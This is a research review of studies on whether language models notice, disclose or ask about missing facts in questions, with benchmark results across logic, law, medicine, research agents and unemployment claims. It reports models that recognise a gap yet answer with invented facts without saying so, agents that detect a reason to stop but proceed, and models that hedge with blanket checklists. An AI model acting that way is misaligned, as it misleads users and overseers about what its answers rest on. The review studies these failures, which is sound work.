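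The earlier lists have no category for a complete question such as "Where is the Colosseum?", whereas Lee and colleagues define two. A model given only a list of faults will probably report one even when the question is complete.

Jain and Garimella (2025) have the model suggest several times what might be missing, without giving it a fixed list. They look for agreement among the suggestions, then have the model check the source text again. They designed this method for questions about a supplied text, where they say simple prompts often fail when the answer requires inference.

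### Solving for the missing variable

In logic and mathematics, we can work out exactly what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) treats a question as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables, the values each may take, rules that connect the variables, the values already known and a target variable to find. The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values do not determine the target. Every underspecified problem in QuestBench needs exactly one more value, and the model has to choose the right question from a list.

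In their smallest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. If *x*₀ is the number of eggs she started with, *x*₁ the number she ate and *y* the number left, then *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ = 1. Asking for *x*₁ adds nothing because it is already known, while learning that *x*₀ is, say, 6 gives *y* = 5, so the right question is how many eggs she started with.

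Li and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem in four ways:

- the number of variables (three for Janet)
- the number of rules (one)
- the depth of a search that works backwards from the target (one step)
- the expected number of random guesses needed to hit a right question, which is (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1) for *n* variables of which *s* would settle the answer (here 4/2 = 2)

The logic problems give rules about an imaginary Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether she has another trait. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange toy blocks when one fact about their starting position may be missing. The maths problems are school exercises with one number removed. The table gives the percentage of right choices made by models from 2024 and early 2025 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

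| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths as equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary search program, ten steps deep | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

The maths problems average three or four variables, compared with about 38 in logic and 46 in planning. On the logic problems, o1-preview did worse as each of the four measures rose, and the expected number of guesses had the strongest link with its errors (a rank correlation of −0.41).

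Li and colleagues argue that finding the right question is a separate skill from solving the problem. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question for only 27.4% of them. This is weak evidence, because the answers are true or false and solving one of several versions was enough to count, but later work supports the conclusion.

### When several facts are missing

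That later work is *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a Harvard study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026). It extended QuestBench to problems that lack several facts, and added problems from gene regulation, medicine and the game of Twenty Questions. The study uses *k* for the size of the smallest set of unknowns that always settles the answer. Suppose a tenant asks when they can leave. On a rolling tenancy they must give whatever notice the agreement requires, and on a fixed term they must wait until it ends. Here *k* is 2, because an adviser may need both the type of tenancy and the notice period, although the type alone is enough if the term is fixed.

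The models nearly always recognised that something was missing. They judged only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems to be complete, though this figure does not show how often they would judge a complete problem to be incomplete. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. When they had to name the missing facts, no model picked exactly the right set for more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. The models could solve the logic problems once they had all the missing values, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask.

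In another test, the models could ask for one fact at a time, usually for up to ten turns, and answer when they were ready. Huang and colleagues recorded whether the facts a model had gathered before answering were enough to determine the answer. The table gives the percentage of logic problems on which the facts were enough, for models from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
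|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high reasoning effort) | 97.8 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 60.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |

GPT-5's 100% is not comparable with o1-preview's 49.9% on QuestBench, where a model had only one choice. When one fact was missing, GPT-5 took 2.1 turns on average, and in 58.5% of those problems it kept asking after it had enough information. The Gemini models asked less and often stopped too soon. On gene regulation, the order was reversed. With four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information to identify the network's final state in 90.6% of cases, compared with 62.8% for GPT-5, so neither model is generally better at stopping when it has enough information.

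In medicine, the order of the questions also mattered. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a patient has pain in an upper limb, and the model has to find out that the pain is worst in the hand before it makes sense to ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold. Models that asked in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often, even when they collected every fact they needed.

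Scoring only final answers would have hidden much of this. On logic problems with three missing facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 69.8% of the time but had enough information only 38.0% of the time, so at least 31.8% of its runs ended in a correct answer that the facts did not yet justify. The prompt had told the models that the initial facts were insufficient and that they must ask before answering, yet they still answered without all the facts they needed. This suggests that a model that states one assumption may be leaving out others.

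## Why models that notice a gap often do not mention it

A model can recognise a gap without disclosing it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared recognition with disclosure on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. The study tested ten models from 2023 to 2025 in three settings. In the first, each model answered the questions. In the second, it received a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, GPT-5-nano read the answers and recorded whether each one answered, refused or asked for clarification. The table gives percentages for prompts that contained only the question.

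| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Difference | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 23.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 18.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 0.7 |
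| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

Eight of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Seven models answered over 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%.

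The models recognised ambiguity less well than their results on ambiguous questions alone suggest, because they often called clear questions ambiguous too. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Several other models did only slightly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did best, with a difference of about 24 percentage points, which shows a real but modest ability to recognise ambiguity. Some of AmbigQA's labels are disputable, so a few of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the dataset. GPT-4.1 still asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, so even after allowing for its tendency to call clear questions ambiguous, it recognised ambiguity more often than it asked about it.

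Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and GPT-4o's from 0.5% to zero. The share of questions that GPT-4o called ambiguous also fell, from 80.3% to 62.4% for ambiguous questions and from 61.9% to 35.8% for unambiguous ones. The rates fell even though passages that mention two films of the same name should make the ambiguity easier to spot. Su and Cardie infer that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer.

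The study doesn't show how often the models stated an assumption, because the judge had no category for it. "Sterling Holloway, in the 1967 film" would count as a plain answer. In the first setting, the models were also asked for a direct answer, which discourages questions. The judge's labels are sometimes inconsistent too. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, but marked only 91.7% as answers with neither a question nor a refusal. One appendix table lists the Claude models as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so their versions are uncertain.

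### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, so researchers can look there for the point where the model notices a gap. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems and compared models' responses to the incomplete and complete versions. They counted a response as abstaining if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the information.

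| Model | Tokens per response, complete problems | Tokens per response, incomplete problems | Abstained on incomplete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024, not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024, not a reasoning model) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 (2024) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times more text when a premise was missing, and most of them abstained less often than the ordinary models, though OpenAI's o1 had the highest abstention rate in the table. In 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the problem might not be solvable, on average at the second step of its reasoning. It then kept writing, going back over the question and proposing assumptions that it then questioned. It used "perhaps", "maybe"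 or "might" about 45 times per response, compared with four times for complete problems.

Stricter measures of noticing than a single expression of doubt give lower figures. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to check whether the reasoning explicitly recognised that something was missing or ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025) did so on 45.3% of incomplete questions and abstained on 18.6%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (2025) did so on 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Each model therefore abstained only about two times in five after recognising a gap.

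These figures also show what share of failures occur after the model has noticed the gap. The DeepSeek model failed to abstain on 81.4% of the questions, and its reasoning had recognised the gap in about a third of those failures. For the Qwen model, the share was about 40%. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applied a still stricter test, whether the reasoning recognised that the model needed to ask the user. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus met it in 19% to 28% of their failures on problems with missing premises. In one example, the model reasons that the best approach is to request more details and drafts the question, but then replies with a final answer. By these stricter measures, the models had not recognised the gap, or the need to ask about it, in most of their failures.

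A model's reasoning may not show what it could have said if it had stopped sooner. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted five reasoning models partway through unanswerable maths problems and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have run out of space without concluding, it correctly said "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. Most of the models could also explain why the problem was unanswerable when asked, although that request reveals that something is wrong.

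Liu and colleagues found more telling evidence in the models' internal states. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the numbers a network computes as it runs, to separate answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were over 80% accurate. The models' confidence in "I don't know" was lower in the failures than in the successes, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the tendency to abstain is present but too weak to interrupt the reasoning.

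*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open-weight reasoning models tended to first mention missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. People given similar questions spent about as long on the incomplete ones as on the complete ones. When people answered an incomplete question, they sometimes used their own circumstances, for instance naming their own country's leader when asked who the prime minister is. The models more often estimated a missing number, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated with it.

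### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Other questions contain false premises or have no known answer, so the overall scores cover much more than inferred premises. An answer with a caveat can also count as abstention.

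To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. It compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. Abstention (declining to answer) was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on maths and science questions, the main focus of reasoning training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on complete problems, but its abstention on incomplete ones stayed the same or got worse. The models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers.

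A system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, so part of the deficit is default behavior that a prompt can change. Tsvilodub and colleagues confirmed the main result in 2026 with six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models. Their prompt already warned that information might be missing, and the reasoning versions still did worse relative to their own accuracy on complete questions.

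### A signal in the wrong place

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a mechanism. At each layer, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If two kinds of prompt produce points in different places, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a *direction* that distinguishes them. Du and Hu computed one such direction for *structurally impossible* questions, which break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models asked for it often answer zero.

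The direction is the difference between the averages for impossible and answerable prompts, after removing the main ways in which answerable prompts differ from one another, such as topic and format. Across 11 models, a random impossible prompt was further along this direction than a random answerable one about 94% of the time, measured before the model wrote anything.

They then compared this direction with the *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average state on harmful prompts and its average state on harmless ones. Earlier research had linked the refusal direction to declining harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here the cosine averaged 0.087, so a model's state can move a long way towards "impossible" while barely moving towards "refuse".

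A direction that correlates with impossibility might still have no influence on the output. To test this, Du and Hu *steered* four models by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction from the internal state while the model wrote its reply. In Mistral-7B, adding it made the model treat valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions that it had previously challenged. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more frequent than with a random direction of the same size. The other three models responded less consistently, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for Qwen3-14B on maths. Still, the results suggest that the information is present and can affect the reply, but is poorly connected to the behaviour that would use it, which Du and Hu call a failure of *routing*.

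This finding may not carry over to disclosure, because refusing harmful requests is only one way of not answering, and a model that says "assuming you rent in England" isn't refusing anything. Du and Hu also built a direction from the difference between impossible questions that a model challenged and those it answered anyway. Its cosine similarity with the impossibility direction was about 0.40, so the impossibility signal is partly connected to challenging the question, which is more relevant to disclosure than refusal is.

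The other reason is that impossible questions differ from underspecified ones. One fact about the user may settle the tenancy question, but no such fact would give the cotangent of −540° a value. Du and Hu's closest test to underspecification used questions whose answers were missing from an accompanying passage. The models abstained so rarely on these that Du and Hu could not properly test subtracting the direction, and adding it had weaker effects than on maths and code. Liu and colleagues probed models on problems that included some with deleted information, which is more relevant here, but they did not steer the models.

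### Models from 2026

The newest evidence comes from related tasks, not from ordinary questions with missing premises. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents stop when a reason not to act emerges during a task. Claude Opus 4.7 detected the reason but proceeded in 17.5% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 28.1%, Kimi K2.5 in 34.0% and the older GPT-4o in 32.3%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 missed the reason in only 1.0% and 3.1% of runs, so proceeding after detecting it accounts for about 85% and 87% of their failures. GPT-4o missed it in 8.6% of runs, and Kimi K2.5, though also a recent model, in 16.5%. A model that detected the reason may not have understood what it implied. Huang and colleagues point out in the Harvard study that an assumption adopted early in a conversation affects every later turn and may show only in the final answer.

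Recent models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions that had a correct option, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across eight models, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model has noticed a particular problem. The difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that how readily a model abstains by default depends on how its developer trained it.

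### Explanations from training

The explanation with the most experimental support is that training rewards correct final answers. If every training question is complete, and a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

Gu and colleagues tested a different reward, on a mixture of complete and incomplete questions. On an incomplete question, abstaining earned 1 and answering earned 0. On a complete one, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining −1. Let *q* be the probability that the question is incomplete, given what the model can tell, and *c* the chance that it would answer a complete one correctly. Then the expected rewards are:

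- for abstaining, *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1
- for answering, (1 − *q*)*c*

Abstaining does better only if *q* > (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*), which is about 0.66 when *c* is 0.9. Even with this reward, answering does better when there is a 50% chance that something is missing. A model could therefore have learned to express doubt and answer anyway because doing so was usually rewarded.

After this training, abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7% in the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 63.6% in the Qwen model. The share of recognised gaps that led to abstention rose from about 40% to 81% and 92% respectively. Instructing the models without this training to check for missing information before answering worked about as well. The experiment shows that rewards can change the behaviour, but not that the original rewards caused it.

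Tülu 3, an open model, allows a closer test of the cause because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, though, abstention dropped most sharply in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example responses. They suggest that those examples included few questions with missing context, but they did not retrain the model with more such questions to test this.

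Two other experiments support the explanation based on exam-style data. When Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, its responses became longer and it abstained less. Huang, Qin and colleagues trained two copies of another Qwen model on examples that included clarifying questions. The copy that learned from the answers alone asked about missing premises in 78% of problems, compared with 57% for the copy that also learned from the reasoning. So the reasoning a model imitates can weaken its tendency to ask, even when every training example with a missing premise ends in a question.

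Fan and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that does too little to limit length. Tsvilodub and colleagues' results suggest that length is not the main cause of the failure to abstain. The researchers rewarded models for correct answers and correct abstentions, without penalizing length, and abstention improved even though the reasoning on incomplete questions became only about 7% shorter.

Rater preferences are the least supported explanation. Su and Cardie argue that models learn to hide ambiguity because raters prefer responses that look helpful, but they tested only finished models and did not vary the ratings. In Tülu 3, abstention on missing context fell sharply before the stage that trained on preferences between responses, and that stage raised abstention in most categories. Post-training also did not create the separation that Du and Hu measured between the impossibility and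 refusal directions. In six comparisons of models before and after post-training, the two directions were already nearly orthogonal beforehand, and their average cosine rose by only 0.037. For impossible questions, at least, post-training seems to have left the two unconnected.

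## How often models state their assumptions, and how this is measured

Su and Cardie found that models rarely ask for clarification, but their study does not show how often models state an assumption. To measure that, a researcher takes a question that contains every fact needed to answer it, deletes one fact, and gives the model both versions. The model should identify the missing fact when it replies to the shortened version. It should simply answer the complete version, which serves as the control.

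Suppose a tenant writes, "I rent a flat in Leeds from a private landlord. My agreement asks for one month's notice. How much notice must I give to leave?" The answer is one month. Without the second sentence, the question has no single answer. A model that then answers "two months" does not disclose its assumption about the agreement, but one that answers "two months, unless your agreement sets a shorter period" does. If the model adds the same caveat when the question is complete, the caveat was not a response to the missing sentence.

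*PROSE* (2026), a study of models that predict verdicts in criminal cases, sets rules for removing evidence from a case. The remaining facts must not imply the deleted one. Removing "in Leeds" would break this rule if the tenant also mentioned returning the keys to the agent's Leeds office. The editor also must not replace the deleted fact with a statement that it is false. "My agreement says nothing about notice" would break this second rule because it adds a new fact, which makes the answer two months.

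*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), a study of agents' memory, uses a stricter check that necessary information is missing. It pairs each history of events with an alternative that has a different correct answer, then shortens both with the same program. The two results must match byte for byte. The shortened text therefore doesn't show which history it came from and doesn't justify either answer, even if a model given only that text happens to answer correctly. The tenancy question passes this check because a second tenant's agreement might require two months' notice, and without the sentence about notice the two tenants' questions are identical.

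Proving that the control is complete is harder. This is possible in the memory study only in special cases, such as when a marker certifies that the log is whole. A question about somebody's life has no such marker, so the people who wrote it have to judge whether its control is complete. A model may occasionally lose credit for finding a gap they overlooked.

The designer also has to decide which replies count as disclosures. Some tests count only an explicit statement that something is missing, while others also count clarifying questions and conditional answers. For an agent, a disclosure made after an action might count too, if the user can still undo the action.

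### Scoring the gaps that a reply names

When several facts are missing, a yes-or-no score is too coarse. *Precision* (P) is the share of the gaps named in a reply that are real, and *recall* (R) is the share of the real gaps that the reply names. A common way to combine them when a missed gap matters more than a false alarm is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If a reply names *c* real gaps, misses *m* and adds *s* spurious ones, then F2 = 5*c* / (5*c* + 4*m* + *s*), so a missed gap counts four times as much as a spurious one.

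Take a question with four missing facts and two possible replies:

- One reply names two of the missing facts and two spurious ones. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F2 = 1.25/2.5 = 0.50.
- The other names all four missing facts and twelve spurious ones. Precision is 4/16 = 0.25 and recall is 1, so F2 = 1.25/2 = 0.625.

The longer list scores higher even though three-quarters of it is irrelevant. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would rank the short list higher, at 0.50 to 0.40. Favoring recall makes sense in law because a missed fact can lose a case, while a lawyer can dismiss a needless query in seconds.

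However, a model could get that 0.625 by ending every reply with the same sixteen-item checklist, covering the state, the dates, the contract and so on, whatever the question. Scores on incomplete questions can't reveal this, so researchers also need to test the complete versions. F2 doesn't work on those because they have no real gaps to recall, so the natural measure is how often the model reports a gap anyway.

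*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows how misleading recall can be without such a control, using the related task of finding faults in agents' work. In 200 faulty runs, the fault left no trace in the agent's final reply. A judge that read only the final reply could not detect these faults, because its input was the same as for the fault-free versions. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, because it was reacting to features of the scenario, such as a full-price refund. A judge that read every step flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 fault-free ones.

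### Legal questions with missing facts

Vincent, Calloway and colleagues (August 2026) built *InsufficiencyBench*, the most direct test of whether models name missing facts. They wrote 58 complete legal queries and 144 deficient variants, covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated the queries using a list of eight kinds of missing element.

None of the ten frontier models tested had an F2 above 0.46. The median recall was 0.44, so the median model overlooked more than half of the missing facts. If the F2 formula applies to the overall rates, a model with that recall and an F2 of at most 0.46 has a precision of at most about 0.56, so at least four in ten of the gaps it named were spurious.

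Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used the 144 deficient queries in their own evaluation, described in *Thomson*, a report on a model built for legal and other professional work. Each query lacks between one and six facts. One describes a goat that injured two farmhands, but omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. The language model Qwen3-235B scores the replies. A reply gets credit for a missing fact if it names the fact, asks about it or makes the answer conditional on it. The score therefore covers most forms of disclosure, but doesn't measure how often a model stated an assumption instead of asking.

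Vincent and colleagues found that models either hedged on complete and incomplete queries alike or filled the gaps with invented facts without saying so. No model both flagged what was missing from the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly. They could show this only because they had kept the 58 complete queries. Chen and colleagues included no complete queries in their version, so a model could do well on it by reciting a checklist.

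### Research agents

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues used a test they called UNDERSPEC-DR to study how three such agents respond to incomplete queries.

One study examined what people leave out of their queries by following three junior researchers for two weeks as they queried an agent and rewrote any query that produced an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the original lacked. Of those 176 original queries, 45% lacked information about scope, such as a period or population, 37% about technical terms, and 33% about preferences for the answer. Some lacked more than one kind.

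Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. This produced 1,922 variants, 886 of which had lost every kind of information that the original contained. Another model, again GPT-5.4 mini, sorted the agents' responses into three categories:

- *Unaware*: the agent answers without any sign of noticing a gap
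- *Assume*: the agent acknowledges the gap, states an assumption and answers
- *Ask*: the agent asks the user for clarification instead of answering

The table gives the percentage of runs in each category for the variants that had lost the most information.

| Agent | Benchmark | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 87.2 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 86.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
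| | DeepResearch Bench | 48.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 74.3 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 73.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 54.7 | 32.6 | 12.6 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 92.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 84.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 80.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

The agents stated an assumption in 6% to 16% of runs on the first two benchmarks. Only GPT-5.4 asked questions with any regularity, and it asked less often when the query was missing only one kind of information. When only the scope was missing, it asked in 1.7% of runs on ResearchQA and never on the other two benchmarks.

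The high figures for DeepResearch Bench are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often models state assumptions on complete queries. When only the user's preferences were deleted from the benchmark's queries, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 37.9% of cases, even though the deletion barely lowered its average score (from 0.457 to 0.441). It may well state assumptions on many complete queries too.

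The label "Unaware" is also too strong, because it covers any response with no visible sign that the model noticed the gap, and the model may have registered it internally. The classification used the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their final answers, so some runs labelled "Assume" may contain an assumption that the user never saw.

Wen and colleagues scored each answer against the needs expressed in the complete query. Deleting the most information from the queries lowered the average score by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. For the two agents whose citations they checked, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly. A user would therefore receive a well-referenced report on a somewhat different question. In one case, the complete query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the surgical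 context, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

Wen and colleagues found that runs in which the agent stated an assumption ("Assume") had lost more quality than runs in which it overlooked the gap ("Unaware") in three of the four types of deletion. This may not mean that stating an assumption makes an answer worse or fails to help, because agents probably state assumptions more often when the gap is larger. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that a gap an agent overlooks may be mild enough for it to guess the user's meaning, whereas a gap it acknowledges may leave more doubt.

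Some invented numbers show how this could produce the result. Suppose 80 queries lose 0.1 points each when a fact is deleted, and 20 harder ones lose 0.4 points, whatever the agent says about its assumptions. The agent states an assumption on 5 of the easier queries and 10 of the harder ones. The average loss is then

- (5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4)/15 = 0.30 for runs with a stated assumption
- (75 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4)/85 ≈ 0.14 for the rest

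The loss is more than twice as large in the first group, even though stating the assumption had no effect on any answer. The comparison also pools agents and benchmarks that differ greatly in how often assumptions appeared, which could distort it in either direction. A fair test would use the same incomplete queries, randomly instruct the agent to state its assumptions or not, and compare the scores.

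Even that test would miss the main benefit of a disclosure, because only one reply is scored. In another of their examples, the complete query named a species of fungus that traps worms, and the shortened one said only "a fungus". DR Tulu's answer stated which two kinds of system it had assumed the question was about. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 because the complete query asked about neither. A real user could have read that statement and replied with the name of the species, but the scoring doesn't take this into account.

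### Assumptions that a statistical method needs

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, November 2026) covers the newest models but studies a different type of assumption. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and the code should predict which children are at high risk of another report.

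Past records are misleading here because investigated families also received services, which may have lowered their risk. Staff need to know the risk without an investigation. If *Y*(0) is the outcome without an investigation, *X* the recorded facts about the child and *T* = 0 the decision not to investigate, one solution is to train only on the cases that staff did not investigate:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

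This equality depends on two assumptions. The first, *conditional ignorability*, is that among children with the same recorded facts, the decision to investigate had nothing to do with how they would have fared without an investigation. The second, *overlap*, is that every type of child had some chance of not being investigated. If staff investigated the most worrying cases because of something they heard on the phone and never recorded, the first assumption fails and the predictions will be too low, so the analyst needs to know about that assumption.

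Zhang and Coston's main result comes from a prompt that told the models to train only on cases without the intervention. The six earlier models, tested in August 2026, named at least one assumption in 2.4% of 534 responses. The five frontier models, tested in September, did so in 21.1% of 450. The rate depends heavily on the prompt, as shown by adding up Zhang and Coston's counts for individual models. The table covers all three settings and includes only responses that used a method covered by the scoring.

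| What the prompt added | Earlier models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| How the intervention affects outcomes and how staff will use the predictions | 129 of 277 (47%) | 309 of 431 (72%) |
| The instruction to train only on cases without the intervention | 13 of 534 (2.4%) | 95 of 450 (21.1%) |
| The target, the ignorability assumption and the same instruction | 447 of 535 (84%) | 450 of 450 (100%) |

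When the user specified a method, the models mostly applied it without mentioning its assumptions. They were much more likely to name an assumption when they had to choose the method themselves. In the last row, the user had already stated the assumption, so the 100% is not evidence of disclosure.

The figures for individual models vary just as much. When told to train only on cases without the intervention, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses, but in only 7 of 30 for employment and 3 of 30 for healthcare. GPT-6 Sol named one in only 1 of 90 responses across the three settings. A model's high rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

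These assumptions differ from facts about the user, which the user can usually supply. An analyst can't simply say whether conditional ignorability holds, and has to judge from knowledge of the hotline whether it is plausible. The scoring is also lenient, since a response only has to name one assumption, even when the method needs several, and doesn't have to discuss whether that assumption holds.

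The study also found a more encouraging form of disclosure. When the prompt gave no guidance about the problem, 86 of the frontier models' 150 child-welfare responses explained that past decisions affect the recorded outcomes but included code that did not correct for this. Zhang and Coston treat these as mismatches between explanation and code, but 63 of the 86 explicitly warned that the code does not predict what would happen without an intervention. An analyst who reads this warning knows what the predictions mean and can ask for a different method.

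### Deciding a claim on incomplete facts

When a fact is missing, officials are often right to postpone a decision. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance, and withheld facts required for the decision from 56% of them. In one, a worker lost their job for using a controlled substance at work. The law sets five requirements for such cases, and the incomplete version omits the facts for one of them.

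Every system received the relevant law and official guidance. The table shows the percentage of complete cases that each system decided correctly and the percentage of incomplete cases that it labeled inconclusive. The added instructions were to withhold a decision when critical information was missing and to specify what was needed.

| System | Complete, ordinary prompt | Incomplete, ordinary prompt | Complete, added instructions | Incomplete, added instructions |
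|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, the four systems recognised only 15% of the incomplete cases on average. GPT-5.2 had the best overall accuracy at 54%, slightly less than a program would score by calling every case inconclusive. Recognition varied with the number of missing facts. GPT-5.2 identified 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified only 7% of those that lacked one. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact.

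The ordinary prompt probably worsened the results by asking for a "clear determination" in one paragraph. Adding the instructions raised GPT-5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90% but lowered its score on complete ones from 85% to 68%, a drop that a test with only incomplete cases would have missed.

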